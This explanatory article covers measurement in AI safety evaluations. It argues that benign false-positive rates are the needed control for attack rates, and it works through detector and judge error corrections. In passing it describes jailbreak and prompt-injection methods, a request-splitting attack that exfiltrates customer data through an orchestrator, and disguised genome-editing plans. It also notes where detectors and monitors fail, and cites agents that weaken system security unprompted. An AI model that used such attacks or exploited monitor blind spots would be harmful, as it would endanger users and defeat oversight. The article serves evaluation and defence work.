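# Benign false-positive rates as the control for attack rates in AI safety evaluations

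## What a benign run is and why it serves as the control

Evaluators often test the safety of an AI system by attacking it many times and reporting the percentage of runs in which an instrument returns a positive verdict. The instrument is either a detector, which flags what it takes to be an attack or a dangerous action, or a scorer, which decides whether the attack succeeded. A benign control is a set of runs on legitimate tasks, with no attacks, that evaluators check with the same instrument. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the percentage the attacks caused.

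Suppose a team tests a detector for attacks on an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email or a database. The detector raises an alarm on 90 of 100 staged attacks, but also on 88 of 100 ordinary runs in which nobody attacks. An operator who sees an alarm therefore learns almost nothing about whether an attack is happening. The 90% figure is accurate but misleading, because a detector that raises an alarm on nearly every run will also do so on nearly every attack.

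The example is fictional, but real detectors come close to it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text an agent will read). It ran them on harmless tool outputs, the text an agent's tools return to it. JasperLS, a classifier from 2023, flagged 78.5% of the harmless outputs from one agent benchmark and 93.1% of those from another. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none from either benchmark.

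### Terms and denominators

A run is one execution of a model or agent on one task, from first input to final output. In an attacked run, the evaluator adds an attack, such as an injected instruction or a jailbreak (a change to the prompt or settings meant to make a model comply with a harmful request). An unattacked run contains no attack, but it can still be harmful. For example, a user might ask in plain words for help with a phishing website, and an instrument that flags the model's answer may well be right.

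Jailbreak studies use runs of that kind to measure how often harmful requests succeed without a jailbreak, which helps show what the jailbreak adds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Chu and colleagues in which between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests succeeded without one, depending on the model. These runs can't be used to count false alarms, because some of the flags on them are correct. For that, the evaluator needs benign runs, where any flag is an error or needs explaining. Benign runs are unattacked runs whose task is legitimate, whether it is everyday work or something that merely resembles an attack.

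A flag is a positive verdict from either instrument. The attack rate is the share of attacked runs that the instrument flags, and the benign flag rate is the share of benign runs that it flags. Three other rates depend on whether each case is truly positive or negative. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the instrument flags, the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive cases that it misses, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that it flags. For an attack detector, every attacked run is truly positive and every benign run is truly negative, so the fictional evaluation fits in a two-by-two table.

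| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 | TPR = 90/100; FNR = 10/100 |
| Benign runs | 88 false positives | 12 true negatives | 100 | FPR = 88/100 |

Each rate is calculated from one row. The TPR and FNR share the attacked runs as their denominator and always add up to one. The FPR's denominator is the benign runs, so attack data gives no information about it. The rows can differ in size, and with 50 benign runs and 44 flags the FPR would still be 88%. The first column instead gives the share of flags that are correct (90 of 178 here), which changes with the mix of attacked and benign runs.

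The false-positive rate also depends on the unit of counting, because an agent's run can contain many tool outputs and a detector may classify each one. Liu took 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, but those flags were spread across 59.8% of the tasks. An evaluator who counts attacks per run therefore has to count benign flags per run as well.

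### Detectors and scorers

A 90% flag rate on attacked runs is a good result for a detector. From a scorer, the same rate means that the attacks apparently worked, so it counts against the system under test. The scorer's figure is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, many studies compute it over attack goals rather than individual attacks. In one study they examine, the evaluators sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the most promising one and counted the request as one success if that response passed the judge. A benign control for such a figure would have to give each benign task the same 392 chances to be flagged by the scorer.

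A detector's flag is also correct under different conditions from a scorer's: the detector's is correct if an attack is present, and the scorer's if the system did the unwanted thing, whoever or whatever prompted it. Chouldechova and colleagues call the scorer a judge, which may be a person, a simple text match or another language model. They distinguish its verdict from the true success criterion, which evaluators can seldom check directly. An ASR is therefore not a TPR. The attack fails in many attacked runs, so those runs are truly negative, and any that the scorer flags anyway are false positives that count towards the reported attack rate.

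Detectors and scorers both need a benign control, because either one inflates the attack rate if it flags too readily. An oversensitive detector makes a defence look stronger than it is, while an oversensitive scorer makes the system look weaker and the attack more effective than they are.

Evaluations of a defence often report both its attack success rate (ASR) and its false-positive rate (FPR) on benign inputs. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) describes FlowGuard, a detector that stops the model from answering whenever it flags an input. The evaluators count each stop as safe and treat a lower ASR as better detection, so a useless detector that flagged every input would achieve a perfect 0%. They also report FlowGuard's FPR on benign inputs, which is the only one of the two figures that could distinguish it from such a detector.

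*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports results for two guards on AgentDojo. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked runs. The System-1 guard cut this to 4 and the System-2 guard to 2. The two guards stopped attacks about equally well but affected legitimate tasks differently. The agent completed 23 of 32 legitimate tasks with no guard, 22 with the System-2 guard and only 13 with the System-1 guard. Completed tasks are a looser measure than flags, since the agent failed nine tasks without any guard, but it is hard to attribute the drop of ten tasks to anything except the System-1 guard.

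### What a flag on a benign run can mean

When an instrument flags a benign run, the detector or the scorer may be wrong, or the system may have done the unwanted thing without being attacked.

Liu's tests show a clear detector error on an AgentDojo banking task that consists of changing a password and paying a bill. After the password change, the agent receives the confirmation "Password updated.", which PIGuard gives an injection score of 1.00. A deployment that drops flagged text would fail the task. The flag is certainly an error, because Liu obtained the output by replaying the benchmark's own correct tool calls, with no attack and no language model involved. Other mistakes are easier to understand. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), most false positives fell on legitimate content that contains instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing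 system commands.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark with a scorer error. The scorer recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Suppose the attacker wants a database query that extracts bank details, while the user's task needs a query to confirm that a vendor exists. An agent that ignores the attacker and runs the user's query still counts as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attacked runs with a rule that also checks the content of each tool call, such as an email's recipient address, the ASR fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

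Shaw's figures come from attacked runs, but the tool-name rule fires on the user's query even when the planted text is removed. Scoring a few such benign runs would have exposed this fault before anyone published a figure.

The remaining possibility is that the flag is right. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe behaviour by computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person would, when neither the instruction nor the environment contains anything adversarial. In its main example, a user asks an agent to set up one account with restricted access over SSH, a protocol for remote login. The agent enables password login for the whole system, which weakens the security of every account. Jones and colleagues found such cases with a tool that rewrites harmless instructions, within limits of realism, until an agent does damage. With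 Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded on up to 72.5% of its starting points in one group of tasks. Because the tool searches for failures, that figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use, but it does show that they occur without an attacker. If an agent sometimes enables password login without being attacked, evaluators who test an attack with that goal cannot attribute every such change to the attack.

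Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, sorted their benign flags by cause. AgentGuardian learns from harmless runs which tool inputs and sequences of tool calls are normal for an agent, and it flags departures from them. Out of 80 benign test runs it wrongly rejected 8. In 6 others the language model behind the agents had invented file names that did not exist or proposed irrelevant tools, and the flag was correct. The benign flag rate was therefore 14 of 80, or 17.5%, while the false rejections that Abaev and colleagues report amount to 8 of 80, or 10%. (Strictly, the 6 runs with real misbehaviour should leave the denominator too, which gives 8 of 74, or 10.8%.)

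The line between the two groups is not always clear. Four of the 8 wrong rejections involved inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing times up to ten times longer, and Abaev and colleagues concede that these could arguably count as misbehaviour by the agent. Judging such cases requires a record of what happened in each run. The benchmark that Shaw audited kept only overall percentages, so readers could not have sorted its flags into the two groups.

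### Two older practices

A benign run serves the same purpose in a safety evaluation as the untreated group in a clinical trial. According to CACRS's *Controls of Clinical Trials* (2023), a training text, the control group shows what would have happened to the participants without the treatment. It comes from the same population as the treated group, and the investigators follow it in a defined way as part of the same trial. If 88 of 100 patients recover without a drug, 90 recoveries out of 100 with it are poor evidence that the drug works. In a safety evaluation, the attack corresponds to the treatment and the flag to the outcome. The benign runs should likewise use the same system, tools and detector settings as the attacked runs, because otherwise the difference between the two rates could come from any of these.

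An agent can attempt the same task with and without an attack, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Liu used this by planting attacks in AgentDojo's simulated environments, replaying the same tool calls as before, and labelling an output as injected only if it differed from the clean version. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also treats a control or comparison condition as necessary for estimating what a defence adds.

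Chouldechova and colleagues use the trial analogy for a related problem, comparing two jailbreaks, and their warning also applies here. Medical researchers would not compare three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other. Comparing an attack rate per run with a benign rate per tool output is the same kind of mismatch.

The other practice comes from psychology. In the yes/no experiments of signal detection theory, which *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* traces to Tanner and Swets, the experimenter presents a signal in some trials and only background noise in the rest, and the observer answers yes or no each time. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* lists the four possible outcomes as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, which are the four cells of the table above. The hit rate is the share of signal trials in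 which the observer answers yes, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the noise trials, which correspond to benign runs.

The theory also explains how an observer's hit rate can rise without any improvement in perception. The observer says yes once the evidence passes some criterion, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can shift this criterion according to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A laxer criterion produces more hits and more false alarms, so both rates are needed to separate sensitivity (the ability to tell signal from noise) from bias (the readiness to say yes).

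A detector's threshold, the score above which it flags an output, is a criterion in this sense. On a set of AgentDojo outputs with and without injections, Liu found that PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three quarters of the injections and flagged 20% of the benign outputs. With the threshold high enough to flag no more than 1% of the benign outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

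## How to read an attack rate against the benign rate

A reported ASR contains two kinds of flag: successes that the scorer noticed and failures that it flagged by mistake. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 30 of 100 attacked runs, and the scorer has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. It flags 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so the evaluator reports an ASR of 41%. With *a* as the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule:

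expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The rule assumes that the scorer judges one response per goal and errs at the same rates throughout. It gives an average result, and any single evaluation will vary around that average by chance.

The right-hand side rearranges to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *a*. The expected ASR therefore rises from the FPR when no attack succeeds to the TPR when every attack does. If the TPR and FPR are equal, *a* drops out, and the expected ASR is the same no matter how often the attack succeeds.

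If a scorer flags everything or flags nothing, no correction to its flag rate can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a quality gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged 0% of a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check, and it did not use the language model judge's quality scores.

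Scorer errors can make an attack rate look too low as well as too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same algebra for judge models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + FNR) and too low when it is above. In their example, the FPR is 30% and the FNR is 10%, so the crossover is at 75%. A true rate of 10% would appear as 36%, and a true rate of 95% as 87%.

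### Youden's J and the likelihood ratio

TPR − FPR is Youden's J. A perfect instrument has a J of 1, an uninformative one has 0, and a negative J means the instrument flags truly negative cases at a higher rate than truly positive ones. TPR/FPR is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is truly positive by this ratio.

Both numbers distinguish a scorer with the earlier fictional detector's rates (90% and 88%) from one that flags only 2% of true negatives.

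| TPR | FPR | Youden's J | Likelihood ratio | Expected ASR if no attack succeeds | Expected ASR if every attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 88% | 90% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.88 | 45 | 2% | 90% |

If success and failure were equally likely before scoring, a flag from the second scorer makes success 45 times as likely as failure, while a flag from the first barely changes the odds.

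J and the likelihood ratio measure different things, and an instrument can do well on one and badly on the other. A very strict detector with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of 100, so an alarm is strong evidence of an attack. Its J is only about 0.1 because it misses nine attacks in ten. An operator deciding whether to act on one alarm should use the likelihood ratio, whereas an evaluator estimating a rate from many runs needs a high J. J can also change greatly with the threshold. In Liu's results for PIGuard, it is about 0.55 at the default setting and at most 0.02 at the strict one.

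### Estimating the true success rate

An evaluator who knows the scorer's TPR and FPR can solve the first formula for *a*:

estimated *a* = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags that the scorer would produce if every attack failed. Dividing by the denominator, J, expresses the remainder as a fraction of the range over which the observed rate can vary.

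If the observed ASR is 60% and the TPR is 95%, an FPR of 5% gives an estimated true ASR of 55/90, or about 61%. An FPR of 50% gives 10/45, or about 22%. A published 60% could therefore come from an attack that works in most runs or in fewer than a quarter of them. Subtracting the FPR without dividing would give 55% and 10%, both too low, because only failed runs can produce false positives.

A benign control can't measure the TPR, which requires runs in which someone has confirmed that the attack succeeded. Without such runs, an evaluator can set the TPR to 100%, which makes the denominator as large as possible and so gives a lower bound on the true attack rate. In the two cases above, the lower bounds are 58% and 20%, close to the full estimates. The gap would be wider if the scorer missed many successful attacks.

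The correction can also raise a published figure. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that takes spoken input, a human annotator labeled 120 responses from attacked runs without knowing which condition each came from. The judge had flagged 2 of the 21 responses that the annotator considered failures (an FPR of 9.5%) and missed 13 of the 99 successes (an FNR of 13.1%). Correcting the observed ASR of 76.7% across 520 responses for these error rates raises it to about 87%, with an approximate range of 83% to 95%.

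An FPR based on 21 cases is very imprecise, but that has little effect on the estimate in this study. Even an FPR of 30% would lower the estimate only to 82%, because the attack rarely failed and left few runs for the judge to flag wrongly. When an attack seldom works, nearly all the runs are failures, so an error in the FPR shifts the estimate by almost its full amount.

If the observed rate is below the FPR, the estimate is negative. With the 5% FPR and 95% TPR above, an observed ASR of 4% gives an estimate of −1%. A true success rate can't be negative, so a slightly negative estimate means that the data are compatible with zero and that chance shifted one of the measured rates. An estimate far below zero suggests instead that the FPR came from runs unlike the attacked ones. If the observed rate is above the TPR, the estimate is over 100%, which is also impossible.

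Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, also bounds its corrected rate. Its judge flags violations too readily, so *ScopeBench* corrects the results for runs that only the judge can assess and leaves violations established by a mechanical check unchanged. It reports the uncorrected figures as the main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis, which is sensible when the error rates come from a small pilot audit.

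### Why the estimate becomes unstable

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / J²

where *p* is the observed rate over *n* attacked runs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes used to measure the FPR and TPR. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the observed rate, in the FPR and in the TPR.

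Suppose the 60% above came from 400 attacked runs, and the evaluator measured the scorer's errors on 100 failures and 100 successes. With an FPR of 5% (J = 0.9), the formula gives a 95% interval of about 61% ± 6 points. With an FPR of 50% (J = 0.45), it gives 22% ± 20 points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 42%. More attacked runs would help little in the second case, because most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR estimate.

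Rogan-Gladen intervals can become very wide when J is near zero, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He had judge models mark answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, its J was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, and the Rogan-Gladen intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its own interval and, when J is low, making weaker claims rather than looking for an estimator that gives a nicer answer.

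Other estimators work better with a poor judge. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the runs under test, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's overall flag rate. If the judge flags 60% of all attacked runs, but on the sample it flags 58% where people find 25%, the estimate is 60 − 33 = 27%. This calculation doesn't require dividing by J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the TPR, FPR and failure rate together, keeping the first two within ranges that the labelled data support. This adds a little bias but reduces variance when labels are scarce.

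Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled runs differ from the runs under test. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remains valid despite such a difference, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether the response is truly positive. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better method when the labelled runs are a random sample of the attacked runs. If the error rates come from elsewhere, including from a benign control, only Rogan-Gladen is available, and the condition on the judge's errors must hold.

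### One judge, two systems

When evaluators use one judge to compare systems, its false-positive and false-negative rates often differ between the systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured attack success rate is nevertheless 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the second is less safe.

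Two equations give the error rates behind these figures. When half the attacks succeed, accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The expected ASR is the average of the TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for the first system and 1.20 for the second.

| | Expected ASR | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
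| Second system | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The judge has the same accuracy and J on both systems, but it is more lenient with the first. Correcting the second system's ASR with the first system's error rates would give 0.44/0.6, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. Each system therefore needs its own benign control, which the judge's overall accuracy cannot replace. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists each evaluator's FPR separately from its accuracy because false positives directly inflate the ASR.

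A judge's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma trailed by 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero and so wrongly favoured Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

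### Behaviour that occurs without an attack

So far, every flag on a failed attack has been treated as a scorer error. But systems can also do the unwanted thing without being attacked, as the computer-use agents that Jones and colleagues studied did, and a perfect scorer would correctly flag those runs. The evaluator then has to ask how much of the true rate the attack caused.

Let *b* be the share of unattacked runs in which the behaviour really occurs. If the attack works independently of whatever causes the behaviour on its own, a share *b* of the attacked runs would have shown it anyway, and the attack can make a difference only in the remaining 1 − *b*. With *e* for the attack's own effect, the observed rate is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*, and so

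*e* = (observed − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Entomologists call this Abbott's correction, after a method from 1925 for insecticide trials, in which some insects die without being sprayed.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on 50 plainly harmful requests. Vicuna-7B, an open model, complied with 24% of the requests when they were sent unchanged and 64% when they were sent with AutoDAN, which evolves a prompt by genetic search. In counts, 12 requests succeeded unchanged and 38 failed, and the attack added 20 successes, so the excess is 20/38, or about 53%. These figures rely on the verdicts of an evaluator model that Nguyen and colleagues did not validate.

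Another of their attacks violates the independence assumption. It translates each request into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, translates the responses back and keeps the best response. On Vicuna, only 6% of requests succeeded this way, and Abbott's correction gives −24% because the attack suppressed behaviour that the plain requests had produced. In 31 of the 50 final responses that Nguyen and colleagues read, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

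An evaluator may face scorer errors and background behaviour together. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct the observed rates in both the attacked and the benign runs, and Abbott's formula can then compare the results. If the scorer errs at the same rates in both sets, the FPR cancels out:

*e* = (attacked flag rate − benign flag rate) / (TPR − benign flag rate)

If 60% of attacked runs and 20% of benign runs are flagged, and the TPR is 95%, the attack's own effect is (60 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 40/75, or 53%. This result is the same whether the benign flags are scorer errors, real misbehaviour or a mixture. The evaluator still has to tell them apart to estimate how often the system misbehaves, because that estimate depends on the FPR.

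### When the benign rate is the wrong false-positive rate

For a detector, the benign flag rate is the false-positive rate (FPR) that the formulas require, provided that the benign runs resemble those the detector will be used on. A scorer's FPR is the rate at which it flags attacked runs in which the attack failed. Using the benign flag rate as the scorer's FPR assumes that the scorer wrongly flags benign runs and failed attacks equally often.

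A scorer's FPR can be much higher under attack than on the control, as Nguyen and colleagues' results for another model, Llama 2 7B, show. One of their scorers counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. It flagged none of the 50 harmful requests sent unchanged, but 46 of the 50 under the translation attack. Their evaluator model, which also checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, counted one success under that attack. If that count is right, the keyword scorer flagged at least 45 of 49 failures, an FPR of at least about 92%. Anyone who used the control's 0% as the FPR would have left the 92% ASR uncorrected.

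The control understated the error because the attack changed how the model's responses failed. Llama 2 refuses a plain harmful request in stock phrases that the scorer recognises, but a response to a garbled translation can be useless and contain none of these phrases. Other attacks that distort the output carry the same risk. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks that append nonsense strings to a prompt may produce more hallucinated answers, which are known to trigger false positives in common judges.

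Repeated attempts widen the gap between the attack's false-positive rate and the control's. The translation attack produced four responses per goal that the scorer could flag, while the unchanged requests produced one. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of single responses, a control with one response per task will show a 1% false-positive rate. If the scorer's errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 90 failed attempts at the same task about 60% of the time.

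*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers broader evidence that judges do worse on attacked outputs than their usual validation suggests. It compares the verdicts of four judge models with human labels for more than 6,000 responses, most of them from attacks. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, one of these judges, JailJudge, scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%. The sample is unusually hard, however, because it contains only responses that another judge had already flagged. It includes few ordinary refusals, which judges classify easily, so these figures don't give the FPR over all failed attacks.

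The substitution can also err in the other direction. A model normally answers a legitimate question without refusing, so a scorer that flags any response without a refusal phrase would flag nearly every benign run, even when nothing went wrong. The substitution is safest when the cause of the error is present in both the benign and the attack runs, as it is for Shaw's tool-name rule.

Evaluators can test the assumption by reading a sample of the attacked runs that failed and comparing the scorer's error rate on those runs with the benign flag rate. The audio study took its false-positive rate from such a sample, and its evaluators applied the correction only to the attack condition they had labelled. A high benign flag rate is good evidence of a problem with the scorer or the system, but a low one is much less reassuring until someone has also checked failed attacks.

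### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), also known as precision. If a share π of the cases are truly positive, then

PPV = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

For a detector, π is the prevalence of attacks in whatever it monitors, which is usually far lower in deployment than in a test set. For a scorer, π is the true success rate *a*, and the denominator is the expected ASR. In the example with an observed ASR of 60%, about 58 of 60 flagged runs would be real successes if the FPR is 5% (a PPV of 97%), and about 21 would be if the FPR is 50% (a PPV of 35%).

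*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack rates by multiplying the observed ASR by the PPV. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest observed ASR but the lowest corrected ASR. It makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, which gives the judge many opportunities for a false positive. The corrected ASR equals TPR × *a*, so it excludes false positives but also leaves out the successes that the judge missed. It is therefore a lower bound on the true success rate *a*, and dividing it by the TPR would give *a* itself.

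### The objection from a single verified breach

A benign rate isn't needed to show that a vulnerability exists, because one verified breach proves it. If a transcript shows an agent sending a customer's bank details to an attacker, the leak is real even if every benign run is clean. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) when its purpose is an "existence proof", and Nguyen and colleagues accept that one success demonstrates a vulnerability.

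A flag doesn't prove a breach until someone has verified it. In 1,000 attacked runs with no successes, a scorer with a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 50 flags. If a tester reads the flagged runs and confirms a breach, the proof comes from that reading, which is a more reliable check than the scorer.

A single verified transcript also doesn't show how often an attack succeeds, because it could come from an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts or from one that works half the time. Any claim about an attack's success rate, or about which of two systems resists it better, therefore depends again on the scorer's error rates. The transcript also doesn't always show that the attack caused the agent's action. An agent that copies an attacker's account number into a payment has plainly followed the planted instruction, but one that enables password login for a whole system might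 have done so anyway.

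## Choosing the benign runs

A detector's benign flag rate depends on which legitimate tasks the evaluator gives it. In Liu's tests, the rate for JasperLS differed by about 15 points between two agent benchmarks, and the gap can be much larger between different kinds of material. Benign runs generally come from four sources: harmless counterparts written to match each attack, harmless inputs that look like attacks, records of ordinary use, and material generated for the test. A rate measured on one source doesn't carry over to the others.

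### Counterparts matched to each attack

A matched benign run has the same subject and form as an attacked run but leaves out whatever makes the latter an attack. If an instrument flags both runs, it must be responding to something they share.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one language model, the orchestrator, divides a request into steps and assigns them to other agents. The attacker is an employee who sends a single ordinary-sounding request. In one case, the employee asks for a continuous sync of customer account data to a cloud dashboard so that board members can read it on their own devices. Extracting, reformatting and publishing the records are each routine steps, but together they put personal data in an external workspace without the required approval. To detect such attacks, Ahad and colleagues propose a verifier,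 a language model that reads the whole plan and looks for a policy clause that the plan breaks.

One evaluation used ten benign controls, each paired with an attack scenario. A control covers the same business area and mechanism as its attack but stays within policy. For example, it might ask for aggregate figures instead of individual records, or send data through an internal channel instead of an external one. The orchestrator failed to produce a plan for two of the ten controls. The verifier flagged none of the other eight, which is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 31%.

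Prompt Guard, an older relative of the Meta classifier that Liu tested, flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans (79%), but it also flagged all eight of these benign plans. Ahad and colleagues conclude that it detects enterprise automation in general. A control made of small talk or trivia questions could easily have missed this, because such prompts contain no enterprise automation.

The verifier's results on the controls are also more informative than its results on the attacks. Combined with a rule-based check on data flows, the verifier detected all 10 confirmed attacks, but this follows from the definition, because a request counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier had classified its plan as unsafe. The verifier flagged 10 of the 14 total requests.

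These controls do not match the attacks perfectly, because a language model wrote the 14 attack requests and the researchers wrote the controls. The researchers had built the generating pipeline to produce policy violations, so they wrote the benign requests by hand. Phrasing mattered for the attacks, where 71% of the model-written requests succeeded but only 44% of a set written by the researchers did. Some of the difference between the verifier's verdicts on attacks and controls could therefore come from who wrote them.

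*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) uses many more controls. BioFirewall screens genome-editing plans, including those written by AI agents, and allows each plan, sends it to a human reviewer or refuses it. In one test, Ali and colleagues took plans that the screen refuses and disguised them with cover stories, injected instructions or altered spelling. None of the 46 disguised plans got through. They point out that a screen that refuses everything would achieve the same result, which is why they also tested legitimate plans.

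BioFirewall also has a monitor for hazardous projects split across several calls, each of which may look harmless. For each of three categories of such attacks, Ali and colleagues generated 60 attack sessions and 60 benign ones. The monitor caught every attack session and flagged no benign ones, but the lack of false positives was partly luck, because the sessions are randomly generated. When they repeated the test with 20 random seeds, the monitor flagged one of the 60 benign sessions in one category for 12 of the seeds.

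In that category, the attacker orders a DNA construct as overlapping fragments for later assembly. A variant of the monitor's rule responded to short patterns that occur in DNA by chance and flagged 21.7% of the benign sessions, a fault that attack sessions alone could not have revealed.

The benign sessions match the attack sessions more closely in some categories than in others. In the fragment category, an attack session orders three to six overlapping pieces and a benign session orders three to five unrelated ones, so the main difference is the overlap that the monitor should detect. In another category, an attack session makes 26 to 40 deletions totaling more than a million base pairs, while a benign session makes two to four insertions totaling at most 8,000. A monitor that flagged every session with more than ten calls would score perfectly in this category. The monitor flagged none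 of the benign sessions there, but that is little evidence of how it would treat a legitimate project with many edits. The fragment controls also have a gap, because joining overlapping fragments is a routine laboratory method and no benign session does it.

Benign runs matched to the attacks test whether an instrument can tell an attack from the most similar legitimate behaviour. They are a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in ordinary work, because most of that work looks nothing like the attacks.

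### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Look-alikes share surface features with attacks in general but are not paired with any particular attack. Researchers have built test sets from them to measure over-defence, where a detector flags harmless text, and over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request.

*PIGuard* (Hao Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless sentences for testing over-defence in prompt-injection detectors. Li and colleagues looked for words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences around them. The set has 113 sentences each with one, two and three such words. Some leading detectors classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly, a false-positive rate of about 40%.

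Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote the prompts in *XSTest* by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. BioFirewall's benign plans serve the opposite purpose, which is to expose a system that rejects everything.

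For *OR-Bench*, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound harmful, and used other models to check the results. This produced about 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models had refused them.

Flag rates are usually much higher on such sets than on ordinary traffic because the people who build the sets include many prompts with features that cause errors or, as with the hard subset, select prompts on which models have already failed. Suppose a detector flags 40% of look-alikes and 0.5% of all other harmless inputs. If look-alikes make up 1% of harmless traffic, the detector flags about 0.9% of that traffic. Reporting 40% as its false-positive rate would overstate false alarms more than fortyfold.

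A low false-positive rate on look-alikes doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmless text, because a test built around words like "ignore" doesn't cover that text. Li and colleagues trained the detector PIGuard specifically to reduce over-defence, yet in Liu's tests it still flagged many harmless tool outputs, including the password confirmation.

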